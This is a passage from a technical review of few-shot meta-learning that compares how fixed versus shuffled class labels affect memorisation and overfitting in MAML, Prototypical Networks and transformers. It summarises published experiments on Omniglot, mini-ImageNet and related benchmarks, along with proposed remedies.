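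The file *task_sampler.py*, from the open-source library easyfsl, comes close to this sampler. It draws classes at random but then collects their identification numbers in a Python set, and numbers the classes in whatever order the set returns them. In the standard Python interpreter, that order depends almost entirely on the identification numbers rather than the order of the draw. For example, five numbers below 32 come out in ascending order. A MAML model trained on these episodes could exploit this ordering, but it makes no difference for some other methods.

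### Methods that ignore the numbering

Prototypical Networks are one such method. If the sampler changes the boxer's number from 1 to 4, the average of the boxer's support embeddings does not move, but it becomes prototype 4. A query that was nearest to it still is, so the prediction also changes from 1 to 4. The error and the resulting weight update are the same under either numbering. The same is true of basic Matching Networks, where the support labels only determine which class each vote goes to. Rajendran and colleagues confirmed that renumbering the classes within fixed groups did not change the accuracy of either method.

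This seems to contradict *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which describes reassigning the labels after each update as "a critical step" in training Matching Networks and says this prevents the model from learning a consistent mapping between a category and a label. A basic Matching Network cannot store such a mapping, but Ritter and colleagues used the full-context version, in which a recurrent network reads the support images in sequence, so an image's position can influence its embedding. If the images always arrived in label order, this network could in principle learn that boxers come first and match them to the first position. Reassigning the labels would prevent that, although Ritter and colleagues don't make this argument.

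Prototypical Networks also expose a weakness in the formula for complete memorisation. One that is trained on fixed-label tasks and gets every training query right will always label a boxer 1. Its answer can be predicted from the query image alone, so the mutual information is zero, even though the network works out each answer from the support set. Swapping two of the support labels would distinguish it from a model that ignores the support set, because only the Prototypical Network's predictions would swap too.

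### Class mixing and image augmentation

The standard sampler randomly renumbers the classes and puts them into new combinations (class mixing). Rajendran and colleagues separated these two effects by dividing the training classes into fixed groups. In one version, the groups keep their numbering throughout. In another, which they call intrashuffle, the sampler renumbers the classes within each group. They call the standard procedure, which both renumbers and mixes classes, intershuffle.

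Yin and colleagues' version mixes classes but gives each one a permanent number. Each episode draws one class for each number. Their appendix describes the classes as divided into disjoint sets, which could also mean fixed groups. The table shows how many different 5-way tasks each scheme can make from 64 classes, counting a new numbering of the same classes as a new task. The fixed groups use only 60 classes, because 64 doesn't divide evenly by five.

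| | Permanent numbers | New numbers in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of classes | 12 | 1,440 (intrashuffle) |
| New combinations of classes | 342,732 (Yin and colleagues) | 914,941,440 (standard sampler) |

Having more tasks does not by itself prevent memorisation. One fixed classifier can solve all 342,732 tasks in the lower left cell, but none can solve all 1,440 in the upper right. Mixing helps differently, by making the model distinguish each class from a wider variety of others. Of the two, only mixing can help Prototypical Networks.

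Ordinary image augmentation, such as cropping a photograph or slightly tilting a drawing, changes the image but keeps its label. Rajendran and colleagues call this "CE-preserving", where CE stands for conditional entropy, and they call label shuffling "CE-increasing". Augmentation makes the training images more varied, but if each class keeps the same label number in every task, a model can still memorise which number goes with which class. Rotating Omniglot characters by multiples of 90 degrees creates new classes instead. The sampler then has more classes to combine into tasks, but a fixed classifier could learn those classes too if their numbers were permanent.

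Santoro and colleagues combined slight rotations and shifts, quarter turns, and label shuffling. Mureja and colleagues tested the slight rotations and shifts separately, with shuffled labels throughout. Accuracy on a character's second appearance went from 85.6% to 86.5% for their own network, and from 66.7% to 65.5% for their version of Santoro and colleagues' network.

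## What happens when class labels stay fixed across training tasks

The standard sampler shuffles labels by default, so measuring the effect of shuffling requires removing it. Rajendran et al. and Yin et al. each did this with Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, changing only the meta-training episodes. Meta-test episodes still used new classes with arbitrary label numbers, so a lower score reflects what the model learned in training rather than a harder test. In both experiments, fixed labels seriously harmed MAML's performance on mini-ImageNet. The Omniglot results differed widely, with one MAML model scoring 98.1% and the other 7.8%.

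### Permanent groups of classes

Rajendran and colleagues compared three ways of constructing training tasks. In the first, classes stay in permanent groups and keep permanent label numbers. If the boxer shares a group with the komondor and three other classes, it always appears with those four and always has the same number. The second, intrashuffle, keeps the groups but assigns new numbers in each episode. The third, intershuffle, is the standard procedure.

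For MAML, the researchers adapted Finn and colleagues' code and kept its network and settings. They trained on mini-ImageNet for 60,000 steps of four episodes each, or 240,000 episodes. With 12 permanent groups, each group appears about 20,000 times, although the photographs vary. The standard sampler can draw 7,624,512 different sets of five classes, so the same amount of training covers at most about 3% of them. The researchers measured accuracy on the validation classes every 1,000 steps and tested the version of the model that scored best, a practice called early stopping.

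They also collected a small dataset, D'Claw, which shows objects held between the fingers of a robotic claw. The model has to decide whether an object is oriented correctly, so each of the ten objects has two classes, with 35 photographs per class. They used six objects for training, two for validation and two for testing, and averaged the reported score over three such splits.

The table gives accuracy on 5-way 1-shot test episodes, except for D'Claw, which is 2-way 1-shot. Guessing would score 20%, or 50% on D'Claw.

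| | Permanent groups and numbers | New numbers within permanent groups | New groups and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| mini-ImageNet, Prototypical Networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| mini-ImageNet, Matching Networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

Label shuffling is not always automatic. In D'Claw, the labels have a natural meaning, 0 for incorrect and 1 for correct, so someone building such a dataset would have little reason to swap them. A model trained with fixed labels may learn how the six training objects should look, which would not help it judge a new one. Swapping the labels at random raised accuracy on new objects by 7.3 points.

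### Label order and class variety

On mini-ImageNet, MAML scores 15.8 points lower with permanent groups than with the standard procedure. Renumbering the classes within the same 12 groups recovers 12.5 of those points, and drawing new groups recovers the other 3.3, so most of the loss comes from the fixed order of the labels. The table has no margins of error, but Finn and colleagues reported a margin of 1.8 points for one-shot MAML on this benchmark. The effect of label order is much too large to be chance, but the effect of class variety on MAML is less certain.

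Prototypical and Matching Networks, which ignore the numbering, lose 4.7 and 6.0 points, and all of that comes from the lack of variety.

Variety matters for them because of how they learn their embeddings. With 12 permanent groups, the network only has to tell each class apart from four others, so training covers 120 of the 2,016 possible pairs of classes. If the boxer and the French bulldog are in different groups, nothing pushes their embeddings apart, and the network may do badly when it has to distinguish two new breeds. With the standard sampler, every pair of classes eventually appears together in a task.

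An ordinary classifier's labels also stay fixed, but it learns to separate all 64 classes at once. Finn and colleagues report that nearest neighbours on such a classifier's features reach 41.1% on one-shot mini-ImageNet, well above the 32.5% and 33.8% in the table. The code and settings differ, so the size of the gap means little, but the result suggests that fixed labels need not damage the features as long as training compares enough classes.

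Comparisons between rows of the table are less reliable than those within a row, so the table doesn't show that MAML is the better method. Prototypical Networks score only 37.2% even with the standard procedure, compared with the 49.4% that Snell and colleagues reported. Rajendran and colleagues ran them using Meta-Dataset's code and default settings, without tuning them for mini-ImageNet.

Mixing could also help because test episodes combine classes at random, and mixed training episodes resemble them more closely than 12 permanent groups do. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of variety. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) offers some evidence from time-series data. It compared uniform sampling of training tasks with sampling that favours variety. Favouring variety lowered performance on one dataset, where it emphasised tasks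 unlike the test tasks, and raised it on another, where it emphasised similar ones. If the same holds for images, mixing classes helps few-shot models at least partly because the test episodes mix them too.

### One permanent number per class

According to the main text of their paper, Yin and colleagues kept each class's label fixed but varied which classes were grouped together. In 5-way mini-ImageNet, four of the labels have 13 classes each and the fifth has 12, so the boxer appears with about 51 of the other 63 classes instead of four.

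With fixed labels, MAML did little better than chance on one-shot tasks, scoring 26.3% on mini-ImageNet (chance is 20%) and 7.8% on 20-way Omniglot (chance is 5%). With shuffled labels, Finn and colleagues reported 48.7% and about 96%. More support images helped but did not solve the problem, as five-shot accuracy with fixed labels was 41.6% on mini-ImageNet and 50.7% on 20-way Omniglot. A regularised variant, MR-MAML, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

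The paper's appendix leaves some doubt about how the sampler worked. It describes 60 disjoint sets for Omniglot and 13 for mini-ImageNet. These could be permanent groups like those of Rajendran and colleagues, since 1,200 characters make exactly 60 groups of 20. They could also be a loose description of the scheme in the main text, where the sampler fills each label from its own pool of 60 characters, or about 13 mini-ImageNet classes. Thirteen fits neither reading perfectly, because 64 classes leave one group, or one label's pool, a class short. Yin and colleagues' published instructions for their code don't show which reading is right, because they cover only a separate experiment on predicting object orientation.

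A later paper, *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), removes some of the doubt because it follows the same scheme and describes the sampler explicitly. Each class keeps the same number throughout training, while tasks use new combinations of classes. In that paper, MAML scored 32.9% (±1.7 points) on one-shot mini-ImageNet and 52.0% on five-shot.

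Those one-shot results fill a gap in the first experiment, because Rajendran and colleagues never tried new combinations of classes without new label numbers. In that condition, or one close to it, Yin and colleagues got 26.3% and Yao and colleagues got 32.9%. Permanent groups with permanent label numbers gave 30.2%. So class variety seems to do almost nothing for MAML while the label numbers stay fixed, whereas new label numbers raise accuracy to 42.7% even when the groups never change. The three papers used different code, so small differences between their scores should be ignored. But fixed-label MAML's accuracy was between 26% and 33% in all three, well below its usual high forties.

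### Pre-update accuracy as a diagnostic

A low score on new classes doesn't show why the model failed. For MAML, researchers can also measure pre-update accuracy, the share of query images that the model labels correctly before taking any gradient steps on the support set.

With shuffled labels, pre-update accuracy on the training classes should stay at chance. In Yin and colleagues' one-shot experiments with fixed labels, this accuracy was above 99% on both Omniglot and mini-ImageNet. The model had memorised its tasks and could label almost every training query without seeing a support image.

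Comparing accuracy before and after the gradient steps separates memorisation from learner overfitting.

| Training classes, before adapting | Training classes, after adapting | New classes, after adapting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Memorisation |
| Much lower than after adapting | High | Low | Learner overfitting |
| Close to guessing | High | High | The model has learned to use the support set |

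Yin and colleagues' five-shot results fit the first row less well than their one-shot results. Pre-update training accuracy was low in the five-shot runs, so the models had not simply stored every number. With five images per class, a few gradient steps may fit a training task well enough that memorising it helps little, although no experiment has tested this. Accuracy on new mini-ImageNet classes was still only 41.6%, more than 20 points below the 63.1% that Finn and colleagues reported for ordinary five-shot MAML. Fixed labels can evidently do harm without complete memorisation, possibly because of learner overfitting.

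A model with low pre-update accuracy may still have failed to learn how to classify new classes. When the sampler renumbers the classes within 12 permanent groups, a model could recognise each group and use the support labels only to work out the current numbering. Its pre-update accuracy would look normal, so only its score on new classes could show that the skill it learned works for those 12 groups alone.

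The check is also unavailable for Prototypical and Matching Networks, which cannot classify anything without a support set. In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) used a different check on a memory-based network similar to that of Santoro and colleagues. The network condenses each support set into a list of numbers, or summary, that it uses to classify the queries. If the summaries of different tasks are nearly identical even though the images are not, the network is probably ignoring the support set. With permanent labels, the distance between summaries was only 0.14 times the distance between the image embeddings. Accuracy in 5-way 1-shot episodes was 23%, barely better than guessing, compared with 45% after training on shuffled labels. In 10-way episodes, it was 11%, compared with 32%. Memorisation is therefore not limited to MAML,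 although even the shuffled-label scores are poor for Omniglot, and the implementation may have had other weaknesses.

### The random seed and the kind of overfitting

Rajendran and colleagues plotted MAML's accuracy before and after adaptation over the course of training on mini-ImageNet. Every run with permanent groups and numbers overfitted, but not always in the same way, even when two runs differed only in their random seed. In one such run, training accuracy was already high before the model adapted, which indicates memorisation. In the other, accuracy rose clearly when the model adapted to the support set, so the model was using it, but accuracy on the validation classes was still poor, which is learner overfitting. The model avoided both memorisation and learner overfitting when trained with the standard procedure.

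A model can solve the 12 training tasks by storing every class's number, or by learning gradient steps that happen to work for those 12 groups. Both reduce the training error, which is all the algorithm is designed to minimize. Small random differences in the starting weights or the order of the episodes could therefore determine which solution it reaches.

This makes pre-update accuracy harder to interpret. An average of 50% over several runs might mean that every model had half memorised its tasks, or that half the models had memorised everything and the others nothing. Results from individual runs are more informative here than an average.

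Authors also use "learner overfitting" differently. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) applies it to a model that fits a task's support images but misclassifies its queries. In Rajendran and colleagues' sense, the model classifies the queries of its training tasks well but fails on new tasks. The plots can distinguish memorisation only from the second kind, because the first would already lower accuracy on the training queries.

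### Why Omniglot survived in one experiment and collapsed in another

Fixing the labels barely reduced MAML's accuracy on Omniglot in Rajendran and colleagues' experiment but nearly eliminated it in Yin and colleagues'. Two other papers tested MAML on fixed-label Omniglot and reported scores in between. All the results below are for one-shot episodes.

| | Classes per episode | Training tasks | Accuracy |
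|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues | 5 | Permanent groups | 98.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | 20 | New combinations | 87.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 | Permanent groups | 22.5% |
| Yin and colleagues | 20 | New combinations, or possibly permanent groups | 7.8% |

The obvious difference between the two original experiments is the number of classes. A model has more ways to be wrong with 20 classes than with five, and if it has memorised its training labels, it has more wrong associations to undo in a few gradient steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues also used 20 classes and their model scored 87.4%. It made about three times as many errors as MAML, which usually scores about 96%, but its performance was far from collapsing.

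Rajendran and colleagues' explanation is that Omniglot has enough training data for a model to generalise despite fixed labels. They must mean enough classes, because their Omniglot training set has fewer images than mini-ImageNet's (24,000 drawings, 20 for each of 1,200 characters, compared with 38,400 photographs). Omniglot's 240 permanent groups, compared with mini-ImageNet's 12, could well explain why it held up better in their experiment. This doesn't explain the disagreement over Omniglot, because the other researchers had about as many characters. Pan and colleagues trained on 1,100, enough for 55 groups of 20.

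Early stopping is a stronger candidate explanation. Rajendran and colleagues say that all their Omniglot models reached 98% "when early stopping is applied", but give no figure without it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the validation classes rose, then declined as MAML began to memorise its tasks, so testing the model from the peak would give a better score than testing the final one. When Rajendran and colleagues asked about the object-orientation experiment, Yin and colleagues said they had trained for a set number of steps and averaged the error over the last 1,000. If they evaluated Omniglot in the same way, they would have measured MAML after it had memorised the training labels.

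Even so, early stopping helps only if the model learns something transferable before it memorises. Rajendran and colleagues also used it on mini-ImageNet, and MAML still scored only 30.2%. No paper reports both the best and final scores of the same 20-way Omniglot run, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Task construction may also explain the difference in scores. Pan and colleagues used permanent groups and scored 22.5%, while Yao and colleagues drew new combinations and scored 87.4%. If the 60 sets in Yin and colleagues' appendix were permanent groups too, both of the very low 20-way scores would come from that design. Rajendran and colleagues scored 98.1% with permanent groups, so the design doesn't always cause a collapse, but their episodes had only five classes. The combination of permanent groups and many classes might cause the collapse. However, one fixed classifier can solve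 every training task under either design, so a model can still memorise when the combinations are new.

Yao and colleagues used the standard network with four convolutional blocks, and they prefer to attribute Yin and colleagues' more severe overfitting to a deeper network. More layers may make it easier to store 1,200 characters and their numbers. Pan and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the opposite. Their simpler network scored 12%, and their more elaborate one, which had a separate image encoder, scored 22.5%. The standard deviations were 7 and 16 points, so the difference may be noise, and the two networks also differ in more than depth.

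Image augmentation may contribute slightly. Yin and colleagues say in a figure caption that they used none. Rajendran and colleagues used Finn and colleagues' Omniglot setup, which includes quarter-turn rotations. If a rotated character keeps the original's label, the model has more images to memorise, which could delay memorisation without preventing it.

Nobody has directly tested any of these explanations. A direct test would require running one implementation with 5 and 20 classes, using both permanent groups and new combinations, and recording validation accuracy throughout. Until then, the 7.8% is best read as proof that fixed labels can ruin MAML on Omniglot, not as a measure of how much harm they usually do.

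### Fixed labels in later research

Either original experiment has less independent confirmation than the literature suggests. Gogoi and colleagues list MAML scores on fixed-label tasks of 7.8% on 20-way Omniglot, 26.3% on mini-ImageNet, 98.1% on 5-way Omniglot and 72.5% on D'Claw. These scores match the two earlier papers to the decimal place, so they were probably copied and, if so, add no new evidence. Gogoi and colleagues describe their own tasks as permanent groups, so their tables may also compare results from two different samplers.

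No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although researchers continue to study related kinds of variation between tasks. *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) trained models on Omniglot tasks with 5 to 20 classes and found that a meta-learner whose output layer adjusts to the number of classes does better than one with a fixed output layer. It argues that some variation between tasks improves meta-learning. However, this result concerns the number of classes and provides little evidence about the effect of permanent labels.

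*Online Task Adaptation via Self-Organisation* (2026) still uses permanent groups. Each task consists of one of CIFAR-100's superclasses, such as the five kinds of fish, with its classes numbered 1 to 5. As in FC100, each superclass is used for either training or testing, but here a class also appears only with others from its own superclass. If the numbers stay the same throughout training, a single fixed classifier could solve every training task, as with Rajendran and colleagues' permanent groups.

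## Other ways to make a model learn from the support set

A sampler can shuffle class numbers but not angles or prices, so a few-shot learner that predicts quantities needs another safeguard against memorisation. Researchers have tested several such safeguards on the problem of predicting which way an object faces.

### Predicting an object's angle

Yin and colleagues built this problem from 65 three-dimensional models of objects such as sofas, aeroplanes and television monitors, with 50 for training and 15 for testing. They used a simulator to place each object on a table and produce 100 grey-scale pictures of it at random angles. The label is the object's angle from its "canonical pose", a zero position that the pictures do not reveal. A full turn spans labels from 0 to 10. Each task uses one object, with 15 labelled pictures in the support set and 15 in the query set.

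A model can learn to recognise each of the 50 training objects and memorise its zero position, so one fixed function can solve every training task without using the support labels. The model needs those labels to infer the zero position of a new object, such as a sofa it wasn't trained on.

The scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better. Plain MAML had an error of 5.39 on new objects. A conditional neural process (CNP), which predicts from the query image and a summary of the support set, had an error of 8.48. If the angles are evenly spread, answering 5 every time without looking at the images would give an error of about 8.3, slightly lower than the CNP's.

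### Limiting what the weights can store

Yin and colleagues propose meta-regularisation, which limits how much information a prediction can draw from the query image and the trained weights. The model then has to get the rest from the support set.

The most reliable version splits MAML's weights into two groups. The encoder weights $\theta$ turn images into features and stay the same in every task, while the remaining weights adapt to the support set. Each encoder weight has a mean and a spread instead of a single value. A training step then goes as follows:

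1. Draw a value for every encoder weight at random, using its mean and spread.
2. Pass the support and query images through the encoder.
3. Adapt the remaining weights to the support set with a few gradient steps.
4. Measure the error on the queries, add a penalty, and update both groups of weights to reduce the total.

The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{query}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta_\mu, \theta_\sigma)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

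The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder weights' distributions are from noise with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 0 for a weight that is pure noise and about 2.3 for a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Precise weights therefore add more to the penalty, and remembering 50 zero positions should take more of them than extracting features that help with any object. The setting $\beta$ controls the penalty's strength. If it is too low, the model memorises, and if it is too high, the encoder cannot store enough to do the task.

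On the angle problem, meta-regularisation cut MAML's error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary regularisation helped much less. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, cut the CNP's error only to 6.86, and adding noise to every weight in the way described above cut it only to 7.73. Both of these methods restrict the whole network, whereas meta-regularisation leaves the part that processes the support set unrestricted.

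Yin and colleagues also tried adding the noise to the encoder's output instead of its weights, but the model still memorised with some learning rates. They suspect that the encoder computed the angle by itself and passed on only that number, which contains so little information that the penalty is very small. Computing the angle from memory takes many precise weights, so a penalty on the weights discourages it.

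A simpler experiment shows more directly how meta-regularisation works. The model had to fit sine waves of different heights, and part of its input was a code that indicated the height. After meta-regularisation, the weights connected to that code were close to zero, so the model had to infer the height from the support set.

Yin and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on new tasks exceeds the average training error by at most

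$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ln\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training tasks and $K$ the number of queries in each. The formula explains why a smaller KL divergence should help, but it guarantees very little here. With 50 objects, 15 queries each and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression is already about 0.9 when the divergence is zero. The case for meta-regularisation therefore rests on the experiments.

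The same method works on fixed-label classification. It raised MAML's one-shot accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3% on 20-way Omniglot and from 26.3% to 43.6% on mini-ImageNet. Pre-update accuracy on the training classes fell from over 99% to chance level, 5.0% on Omniglot and 20.0% on mini-ImageNet, so the model had stopped memorising. TAML, an earlier method, did not prevent memorisation in Yin and colleagues' tests, even though it trains MAML to favour no label before it adapts. Its pre-update accuracy on one-shot mini-ImageNet was 99.4%, and it scored 26.1% on new classes.

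Meta-regularisation is still a poor substitute for shuffling labels where that is possible. On mini-ImageNet, it reached 43.6% with one support image per class and 53.8% with five, while Finn and colleagues' MAML reached 48.7% and 63.1% with shuffled labels. It was less than three points ahead of the nearest-neighbour baseline that Yin and colleagues quote, which scored 41.1% and 51.0% without meta-learning.

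### Adding the same random offset to every label

Rajendran and colleagues applied the idea behind label shuffling to angles. For each episode, they draw a random offset $\epsilon$ and add it to every label in the support and query sets. A sofa in its zero position might have the label 0 in one episode and 2.5 in the next. The model can't determine the offset from the query picture, so it has to infer it from the support labels. The offset must be the same throughout the episode, because separate noise on each label would only make the labels less accurate.

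As with the cyclic shift of class numbers, a model's memory of the sofa's zero position is still useful, but no longer sufficient.

When the offset could take any value, MAML underfit, doing badly even on the training objects. Rajendran and colleagues therefore drew the offset from four values, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which appear to be fractions of a full turn. Four equally likely values add two bits of uncertainty to each label. MAML on its own did best with two values.

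Their most important finding is that more than half of the total improvement came from correcting a setting in the baseline, with no attempt to prevent memorisation. Yin and colleagues had trained plain MAML with weight decay. Removing it reduced the error from 5.39 to 3.74, and adding offsets then reduced the error to 2.34. With weight decay left on, offsets reduced the error only to 4.99, a small change given that the standard deviation between runs was over 1.2.

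Rajendran and colleagues also struggled to reproduce the 2.26 for meta-regularised MAML, although they used the published code and took advice from Yin and colleagues. They suggest that another setting, such as a learning rate, may have been wrong. Their best results came from combining offsets with randomly drawn encoder weights and setting $\beta$ to zero, which removes the information penalty.

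*Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* (Yao, Zhang and Finn, 2021) provides a third set of results, comparing several remedies on the same problem. The table gives the error on new objects in each paper.

| | Yin and colleagues | Rajendran and colleagues, no weight decay | Yao, Zhang and Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MAML | 5.39 | 3.74 | 2.38 |
| Meta-regularisation | 2.26 | – | 2.36 |
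| Random offsets | – | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Task interpolation | – | – | 1.98 |

The errors for meta-regularisation and random offsets are all close to 2.3, while plain MAML's error varies from 5.39 to 2.38. In the last column, meta-regularisation improves on plain MAML by only 0.02, well within the 0.09 margin of error. The angle problem is therefore weak evidence that memorisation seriously harms MAML. Fixed-label classification is much better evidence, because the pre-update accuracy shows directly that the model had memorised its tasks.

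### Creating tasks by interpolation

Yao, Zhang and Finn's own method, task interpolation, makes new training tasks by blending pairs of existing ones. When the labels are angles, it mixes the features of two objects and their labels in the same proportion. For example, mixing a sofa labelled 2 equally with an aeroplane labelled 6 gives an example labelled 4. For ordinary classification, it mixes the features of two classes, such as the boxer and the komondor, and treats the result as a new class with its own number.

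The second version addresses a lack of variety, because it works on tasks with shuffled labels. When Yao, Zhang and Finn trained on only 12 mini-ImageNet classes, interpolation raised one-shot accuracy from 38.3% to 41.6% for MAML and from 36.3% to 41.4% for Prototypical Networks. The benefit shrank as they added real classes.

Pan and colleagues took a different approach, using a regulariser that rewards a model for ending up with different adapted weights in different tasks, relative to how much the tasks' features differ. A MAML model that has memorised its tasks ends up with almost the same weights in all of them. The regulariser raised accuracy on fixed-label 20-way Omniglot from 22.5% (standard deviation 16 points) to 58.4% (standard deviation 14 points).

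These results may be unreliable. The method has a setting $\eta$ for the desired ratio of the two distances, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 37.3% as $\eta$ rose from 1 to 3. But in the formula printed for MAML, $\eta$ is only an added constant, so it cannot affect training. If the code follows the formula, the whole drop is noise. For their memory-based network, Pan and colleagues chose $\eta$ to maximise test accuracy, so the reported scores are too high.

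### Learning from context and learning in the weights

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, can also learn from a support set, but their design doesn't force them to. A transformer reads a sequence and can use any earlier element when it processes a later one. Researchers distinguish two ways for it to label an image. **In-context learning** uses the labelled examples in the current sequence, without changing the weights. **In-weights learning** uses associations stored in the weights during training. In few-shot learning, the context is the support set, and in-weights learning of fixed labels is memorisation.

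Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used Omniglot to test which training data lead a model to learn from context and which lead it to memorize labels. Each sequence contains eight image-label pairs and then a query image. Every character keeps the same label throughout training, usually one of 1,600. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appears three times among the eight examples, and so does one other character, so that the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label. The model can answer these correctly either by using the labels in the context or by remembering the character's label from training. The other sequences contain characters drawn at random, so the context rarely helps.

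Chan and colleagues test in-context learning and in-weights learning separately. To test in-context learning, they show the model four drawings each of two new characters and randomly label one character 0 and the other 1. This is a 2-way 4-shot episode. They compare only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing scores 50%, and an answer can count as correct even if the model gives a third label the highest probability. To test in-weights learning, they use familiar characters with their usual labels but leave the query's character out of the context. Guessing is then right about once in 1,600 attempts.

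More bursty sequences in training led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did adding rotated and mirrored copies to reach 12,800. In-context learning needed both repetition within sequences and a large number of classes.

In another experiment, Chan and colleagues tested conditions between fixed and shuffled labels by giving each character several possible labels and picking one at random for each sequence. One label per character is the fixed-label condition, and using very many approaches label shuffling. The more labels each character had, the more the model learned from context.

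Transformers can learn from context even when labels never change, whereas MAML did badly on most fixed-label tasks. The number of labels may be part of the reason. To memorise the labels, a transformer must store which of 1,600 belongs to each character, about 10.6 bits per character, while a 20-way MAML model needs only 4.3. Chan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments differ in many other ways.

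The transformer's design also matters. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a state of fixed size, never scored above chance on the in-context test, even with the same training data and number of parameters as the transformer. Santoro and colleagues trained a memory network that did learn from earlier items in a sequence, but they shuffled the labels in every episode.

In these experiments, every model that was good at one kind of learning was poor at the other. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank $x$ appears with probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. At $\alpha = 1$, the ten most common of the 12,800 characters account for about 29% of draws. The model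 learned those ten in its weights and still used the context for new characters. With more skew, in-context learning disappeared. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of roughly 1, which may help explain why language models have both abilities.

### The number of tasks a transformer needs

Chan and colleagues varied how often classes and labels recur. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues varied the number of distinct training tasks in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made the tasks from MNIST's handwritten digits. Each task scrambles the pixels of every image with a single random linear transformation and randomly shuffles the ten digit labels. The transformer reads labelled images one at a time and predicts each label before seeing it.

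When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorised them all. It was accurate from the first image in a sequence and did not improve after that. With more tasks, it improved as it read more examples, but only on tasks from training. It had learned to identify which training task it had been given, a case of learner overfitting. It improved on new tasks only when it was trained on at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ tasks and the network was large enough.

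The transformer's training on digits carried over to other kinds of image. Given 99 labelled pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, it classified the next one correctly 62.2% of the time. A network trained on the same pictures by ordinary gradient descent scored 50.8%. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, however, the transformer scored only 19.4%, where guessing would score 10%.

Kirsch and colleagues' figure of 8,192 tasks is not a general threshold for label shuffling, because their tasks differ in their pixels as well as their labels. MAML can benefit from far fewer tasks, such as the 1,440 made by renumbering the classes within Rajendran and colleagues' 12 permanent groups. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) offer a reason for such differences in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*. MAML has a learning procedure, gradient descent, built in, whereas a transformer has to acquire one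 from its training tasks, which takes more of them.

*Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) derives how many training tasks are enough in a simple setting, where the data have $d$ dimensions but only a $k$-dimensional subspace matters, and this subspace is the same in every task. With at least on the order of $dk/R^2$ training tasks, where $R$ is the signal strength, the transformer can learn which directions matter. The number of labelled examples it then needs for a new task depends on $k$ and the signal strength, and hardly at all on $d$. More training tasks therefore reduce the number of support examples needed, as long as the tasks have something in common.

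Kirsch and colleagues also found a benefit in fixed labels. With very many tasks, training stalled for around 35,000 steps before the transformer began to learn. When they used one fixed numbering for part of each training batch, the stall disappeared and the model still generalised. Having an easy task to memorise seems to have helped the model learn to generalise, although they could not explain how.

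*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) builds on randomised labels. It first trains a transformer to find matching items in sequences of random vectors and copy what follows them. It then freezes the internal layers and trains only the input and output layers on Omniglot, with labels that change in every sequence. The model still learns the task, so much of its performance can come from matching and copying, without specialised knowledge of handwriting in the frozen layers. However, a separate network had already extracted features from the images.

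Woerner and colleagues build the randomness into the model. Their transformer represents each class in a task by a vector drawn at random from a shared collection, so it cannot memorise a permanent representation of any class. It also randomly rearranges the image features. They report that the model can classify text and audio after training only on images, and that it handles tasks with up to 20 times as many classes as in training. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, works with a fixed number of classes.

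### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with only bursty sequences and trained for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then gradually faded, while in-weights learning slowly increased. Training error kept falling throughout, so it did not reveal that the model was losing the ability to learn new characters.

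Pan and colleagues saw the same rise and decline in MAML, which makes it more likely that early stopping explains the conflicting fixed-label results on Omniglot.

The fading is surprising because every sequence contained the answer, so the model could answer without memorising. Singh and colleagues propose that copying from the context always leaves a small error. A transformer weights all the earlier images by their similarity to the query, so the matching image never gets all the weight. The weighted vote in Matching Networks has the same limitation. Associations stored in the model's parameters could reduce the error further. Singh and colleagues have not tested this idea.

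Evidence suggests that the two kinds of learning compete for capacity in the network. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer, but deeper networks did not. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, extra width did not consistently improve it, so width probably helped by reducing competition.

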